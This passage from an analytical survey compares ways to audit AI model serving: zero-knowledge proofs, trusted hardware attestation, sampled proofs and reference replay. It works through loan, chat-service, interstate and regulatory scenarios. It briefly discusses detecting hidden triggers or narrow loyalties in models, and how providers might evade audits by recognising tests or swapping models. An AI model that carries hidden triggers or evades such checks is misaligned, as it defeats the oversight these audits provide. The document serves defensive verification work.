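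These tools can give the auditor access to better tests. A provider that refuses to share its training data might allow a program in a TEE to search the data for suspicious examples, or answer specific questions about it with proofs like those of ZKAudit. Benchmark runs in enclaves have so far mostly tested a model's answers, but a program inside the enclave could also read its activations and then use importance sampling to estimate how often rare failures occur. Lamerton and Roger expect methods that examine a model's internals to work better than theirs, and point to earlier research in which simple classifiers trained on activations detected hidden triggers. The auditor would still have to choose what to look for, and nobody has yet tested whether those classifiers can find a narrow loyalty like this one.

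## Which method suits which audit

Scaramuzza and colleagues compared proofs, sampling and trusted hardware using their own tests and published figures. They conclude that full ZK proofs suit on-demand audits, where an auditor asks about one output. They recommend sampled proofs for services that answer a constant stream of requests, and TEEs where the auditor trusts the hardware. These recommendations are a reasonable starting point, but they don't account for model size, and the measurements only partly support them.

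### The ZKMLOps comparison

In the ZKMLOps system, the provider and auditor follow four steps: setup, exchange of keys, proof and verification. The provider can switch to a different proof program without changing the rest. Before each audit, the provider's engineers record the purpose, the model and the chosen proof system, along with any of five desirable properties that the proof system lacks and why they accept each gap. In the credit-scoring example, they accept two gaps: the proof system needs a set-up ceremony, and a quantum computer could break it.

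Scaramuzza and colleagues ran their tests on an Apple workstation with 48 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Parameters | Proof program | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (income) | 110 | ezkl | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33 KB |
| Logistic regression (income) | 110 | snarkjs | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 21 KB |
| Small neural network (credit risk) | 7,800 | ezkl | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 21 KB |
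| MobileNet v2, five versions | 415,000 to 3.5 million | ezkl | 7.7–7.9 s | not given | not given |

ZKMLOps itself added about half a second per audit, which was 29 to 38% of the total time for the small models but a much smaller share for MobileNet.

The MobileNet times are almost identical because ezkl padded all five circuits to the same size, even though the largest version needs 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. The test therefore measures the time for one circuit size, not how the time grows with the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues also ran each version only once.

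For the sampling test, they sent 300 requests through the system and proved a random fraction of them, repeating this three times at each rate. The average cost per request should be the sampling rate r times the proving time, plus a few microseconds for running the model. The table compares that prediction with the measurements:

| Sampling rate r | Logistic regression: predicted | Measured | Neural network: predicted | Measured |
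|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59.4 ms | 58.8 ms | 73.2 ms | 70.9 ms |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9 ms | 5.7 ms | 7.3 ms | 7.9 ms |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 ms | 1.49 ms | 0.74 ms | 0.0048 ms |

The predictions are good for the first two rates and poor for the third, 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a run of 300 requests contains 0.3 proofs on average, and three runs together have about a 41% chance of containing none. The neural network's runs apparently contained none, since its measured time is lower than the 6.7 microseconds the model takes without any audit. The logistic regression had more proofs than expected.

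The 1.49 milliseconds is about 400 times less than the 594 milliseconds that proving every request took in this comparison, although Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the difference as four orders of magnitude. Over a long stream, proving 1 in 1,000 requests would reduce the time by a factor of almost 1,000.

The comparison takes its figures for TEEs from Slalom and Occlumency, which predate confidential GPUs. It lists both as keeping the weights confidential, although neither hides them from the machine's operator. It also describes *IMMACULATE* as combining sampled ZK proofs with a hash chain, but Guo and colleagues used neither in their prototype.

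In the comparison, multiparty computation takes 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic to classify one image. It also requires the parties to be online at the same time and not to collude, and it leaves no file for a later auditor to check.

The recommendations also mix two separate matters, the resources an audit needs and the auditor's trust in the hardware. Whether requests arrive singly or in a stream affects the first. The recommendation to use TEEs where the auditor trusts the hardware is close to a tautology. An auditor needs to know when that trust is justified, which depends mostly on who holds the machine.

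A bank that makes a million decisions a day with the logistic regression could prove every one of them on about seven such workstations, so it would not need to sample. For a large service running a 400-billion-parameter chatbot, proving every answer is infeasible, but FlashProve can prove a single 1,024-token request in about a minute. Full proofs therefore suit on-demand audits of any model the prover can handle, and audits of a continuous stream of decisions if the model is small.

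### The methods side by side

Costs in this table are for language models with billions of parameters, unless it gives another size.

| Method | How a false claim could pass | What the auditor learns | Cost to the provider | Cost to the auditor | Can someone recheck it years later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ZK proofs | Broken cryptography or faulty proof software | The proved statement, often including the answer | 70–95 times the GPU time of serving | Up to 17 seconds per proof | Yes, while the proof system is unbroken |
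| TEE attestation | Broken chip, stolen key or bad code | Only the permitted output, if the TEE is sound | 1–3% if well tuned, a third or more if not | Milliseconds per report, plus code review and checks on who holds the machine | Only with a dated log and a key that was safe at the time |
| ZK proofs of sampled answers | The answer is not in the sample | The same as with full proofs, for sampled answers | r times the cost of full proofs | The same as with full proofs, for sampled answers | Sampled answers only |
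| Proofs of sampled chunks | The fault is in an unproved chunk | Possibly something about the weights, in the current prototype | 22% of a full proof for 7 of 47 chunks | 46 seconds for 70 billion parameters | Proved chunks only |
| Opened paths | The fault is off the path, or the trace is forged | Some weights and internal values | Milliseconds | Milliseconds | No, the auditor has to send live challenges |
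| Reference replay | The deviation looks like rounding, or the answer is not in the sample | All the weights, unless the replay runs in a TEE | Very little | 20–33% of the compute used to generate the sampled answers | Yes, if someone keeps the weights, seeds and software |
| Tests on answers alone | The substitute is similar, or the provider recognises the test | Ordinary answers | None | From under a dollar to thousands of reference answers | Weakly, unless the provider signed the answers |
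| R²esPIR | The provider changes enough labels and misses every canary | A sample of labels | Running the model on a longer list | Milliseconds per label, plus finding canaries | Only if the provider opens its committed labels |

### A loan decision disputed years later

A lender rejects an applicant in 2028. She sues in 2034, claiming that the approved model would have accepted her.

Sampled proofs don't suit a person asking about a single decision, because that decision is probably not in the sample. Statistical tests don't suit this case either, because they describe a large set of answers, not individual ones.

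An attestation would cover a lender's decision on a loan application only if the lender ran the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) at the time. Someone may have extracted the chip's signing key by 2034, so a court hearing the applicant's case then would also need a dated log entry and evidence that a neutral party held the machine.

Full ZK proofs are the best choice here because credit-scoring models are small. At the speed Scaramuzza and colleagues measured for logistic regression, one workstation could prove a month's 10,000 decisions in under two hours, and the proofs would take up about 330 megabytes. The lender could reduce this computation and storage by proving only disputed decisions. But it would then have to keep the old weights and applicants' data for years, and a lender that expects to lose a dispute might claim that the files are gone.

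The proof also has to refer to the right input. In the credit-scoring example for ZKMLOps, the approved inputs are a test set validated by the regulator, which does not include real applicants. If the lender entered an applicant's income as $30,000 instead of $50,000, the approved model might correctly reject her based on those figures, and the proof would still be valid. The lender should give each applicant a signed receipt with the data it used, the score and the commitment to the model. The applicant can compare the data with her application, and the court can check that the proof refers to the same receipt.

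Both proof programs in the tests rely on elliptic curves. If a quantum computer can break these by 2034, the lender could forge a proof then and date it 2028. Publishing a hash of each proof in a public log when the proof is made would prevent this, because the log would show which proofs existed in 2028. For archives kept for longer, Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend hash-based proof systems, although their proofs are larger and slower to check.

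If the lender has kept the committed weights and lets a court-appointed expert see them, the expert can recompute the score. This takes microseconds for a logistic regression, and the judge may find it easier to follow than a cryptographic proof.

### A chat service with a billion requests a day

When an auditor wants to check whether a public large language model service gives customers the model they pay for, full proofs require too much computation. If requests average 500 tokens, FlashProve at its fastest would need about 52,000 H100s running continuously to prove them all.

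TEEs would cover every answer at a much lower cost, but the company would have to run its whole service on suitable chips. Guo and colleagues point out that a service built on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Inferentia chips would need an expensive redesign. The company also holds the machines, so the auditor would have to trust the company not to attack them.

Sampling suits this case well because the number of audits needed doesn't grow with the size of the service. Catching a provider that cheats on one request in 1,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 exact proofs, which one H100 could generate in about four hours.

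If the company won't serve the whole-number model that exact proofs require, the auditor needs a more tolerant test, like the one in *IMMACULATE*, and must choose how sensitive to make it. Of the settings Guo and colleagues tried for Qwen3-32B, the least sensitive detected 0.44% of the 8-bit answers, with an estimated false-positive rate of 2 in 100 million. The most sensitive detected 5.1%, with an estimated rate of 6 in 100,000.

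According to the detection formula, an auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests needs about 6,800 audits with the cautious setting and 590 with the sensitive one. The cautious setting would still produce about 260 times fewer false flags, and its 6,800 audits would take less than 0.3% as long as generating the day's answers. It is the better choice for a service of this size, although the false-positive rates are extrapolated from a few thousand requests.

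A customer who complains about a single harmful answer is in the same position as the loan applicant, since the sample almost certainly doesn't include her answer. But she can ask for a proof of that answer if the company commits to every answer when it sends it and keeps the records long enough for customers to notice a problem. She would learn only that the claimed model wrote the answer, not how often it gives harmful ones.

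### Two states that distrust each other's chips

Two rival states agree to run the same safety test on their most capable models and prove the results to each other, but neither will reveal its model's weights.

TEEs are the first method to fail in an audit between two states, because each state would suspect that the other had ordered its chip maker to hand over the signing keys. Even without the keys, the state under test holds the machine and could use attacks like those of 2025, which needed less than $1,000 of equipment. If the test ran on the other side's chips instead, the state under test would fear a hidden channel that leaks its weights. Running the test on both makers' chips would not remove that risk.

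Replay would require one state to hand over its model. Tests that examine only the model's answers would keep the weights secret, but the state under test could easily recognise the queries and answer them with a safer model.

With ZK proofs, neither state has to trust the other's hardware. The state under test generates the proofs on its own machines, and the other checks them on its own computers with software it wrote itself. They still have to agree on several things:

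- The proof system should not need a secret set-up ceremony, since a state that kept the secret could forge proofs. Hash-based systems avoid this and should also withstand a quantum computer, which one side might build without announcing it.
- Neither state should choose the random numbers alone. Each can pick a number, publish a commitment to it and reveal it only after both have committed. They then use the sum, wrapped around at a fixed limit, which neither can steer. A state that refuses to reveal its number after seeing the other's should count as having failed.
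- As in zkLLMPoT, the state under test has to commit to its model before it sees the test questions, and the other state can use each set only once.

A government could easily supply the computing power these proofs need. A bigger difficulty is that the proofs cover only the model a state declares. The state could declare a weaker model and keep its most capable one in another data centre. None of the methods in the table can detect undeclared computation, so the agreement would also need inspectors or some other way to find undeclared data centres.

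### Trusted hardware with random proofs

An auditor can combine methods so that one catches what another misses. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design for a network in which strangers run AI models for one another. The researchers work for DGrid AI, a company in this field.

Each answer comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE) with a signed attestation, and the user can rely on it at once. A public random draw later selects about 1% of the batches, and the provider must supply a zero-knowledge proof for one request in each. For the other batches, anyone who re-runs the model and gets a different answer can challenge the provider. The two sides narrow their disagreement to one layer and then to one operation, which the blockchain recomputes. A provider caught giving a false answer forfeits a deposit.

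Requiring proofs for randomly chosen answers would limit the damage from a stolen attestation key. With a TEE alone, a thief can pass off any number of false answers as genuine. If each answer also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing an exact proof, the thief can expect to be caught after about 1,000 false answers. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would add 7 to 10% to the GPU time. They don't restore secrecy, however, and an attacker who only copies the weights will pass every check.

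Chan and colleagues' figures come from simulations, and some are inconsistent with each other. They report an average wait of 0.8 seconds when 1% of requests need a proof, and over 1,200 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. By their formula, proving 1% of requests at that speed would add at least 12 seconds to the average wait. The reported wait is plausible if batches are large, because the provider proves only one request per selected batch. If 1% of batches are selected and each contains 100 requests, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. But a provider that cheats on every request could then give about 30,000 false answers before the chance of catching it reached 95%.

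The reported cost of $0.07 per request does not include the random proofs. Chan and colleagues put the cost of verifying a ZK proof on the blockchain at $45, so checking 1% of requests would add an average of $0.45 per request.

The design's challenge layer doesn't work for a confidential model. A challenger has to re-run the model on the user's question, but the user encrypts the question and the weights are secret. The random proofs are then the only check on a compromised TEE.

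The attestation's signed data contains hashes of the question and the answer but not of the weights, so the program in the TEE would also have to check the weights against a built-in hash. The program should use the same whole-number arithmetic as the proof, or rounding differences could cost an honest provider its deposit.

In *AZR*, Virani (2026) varies the method by request. A score based on the money at stake, the exposure to attack and the sensitivity of the data determines whether a request gets a full ZK proof, an answer that others can challenge, or an attestation. For BERT-Base, a small language model, Virani estimates that this would cut blockchain fees by 61% compared with proving every request. Several of the paper's figures are projections, and the saving depends on an assumed mix of requests.

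The idea is useful for audits, but the provider must not control the score. Virani lists score manipulation as a possible attack, which a lender could use to classify a doubtful rejection as low-risk. A regulator could set a simple rule in advance, such as requiring the lender to prove every rejection and 1% of its approvals.

### A proved model in an attested service

An audit can also use both methods, with a ZK proof establishing a model's properties once and a TEE showing that the same model is serving customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest this combination as one way to close the deployment integrity gap. The lender commits to its model and proves that its fairness gap is below the limit. The TEE that scores applicants then computes the commitment to the weights it has loaded and includes the result in its attestation. An applicant or auditor checks that the two commitments match.

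A lender can combine the two methods, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed model is fair and a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show that each decision came from that model. The lender generates the slow proof once per model version, and the TEE adds only a small overhead to each decision. If someone later breaks the TEE, the fairness proof is still valid for the committed model, and the auditor loses only the evidence that the lender used that model.

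Matching the commitments is the difficult part. In ZKMLOps, the commitment covers the compiled circuit, its calibration data and the rounded weights. A service that runs the original floating-point model loads a different file with a different hash. The lender could serve the rounded model instead, or a TEE could certify the link between the two versions, as in the preparation stage that Schnabl and colleagues designed. Even with that link certified, the two versions may give different answers.

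If the lender physically controls the server, the auditor has little reason to trust the attestation. The auditor can then replace the TEE with ZK proofs of live decisions, all tied to the same commitment. For a small scoring model, the lender can prove every decision. For a large language model, it would have to prove a random sample, which would give only statistical evidence that the service runs the tested model.

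### What current rules ask of auditors

Scaramuzza and colleagues present ZKMLOps as a response to laws such as the EU AI Act. They write that the Act requires evidence that high-risk systems meet obligations on transparency, robustness and human oversight, but they cite no provision that calls for a ZK proof or an attestation. They describe their proofs as material for an auditor, who still has to decide whether the system complies.

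In the United States, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments for each company:

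- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of the five specifies what evidence the auditor should see or how to verify it. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline.

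In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements. But the criticism is fair, because two companies could meet the commitment with audits of very different quality.

If an auditor has business ties to the company it audits, outsiders have little reason to believe its written opinion, but they can check a zero-knowledge proof themselves. They would still have to ask who chose the statement to prove, because a friendly auditor could choose one that is easy to prove.

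Desai welcomes a new service from the accounting body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A company could change its model the day after a test. Auditors under the accord could require a commitment to the weights of each model they test, whatever else they ask for. Making the commitment takes the company little effort, and any later proof or attestation can refer to it.
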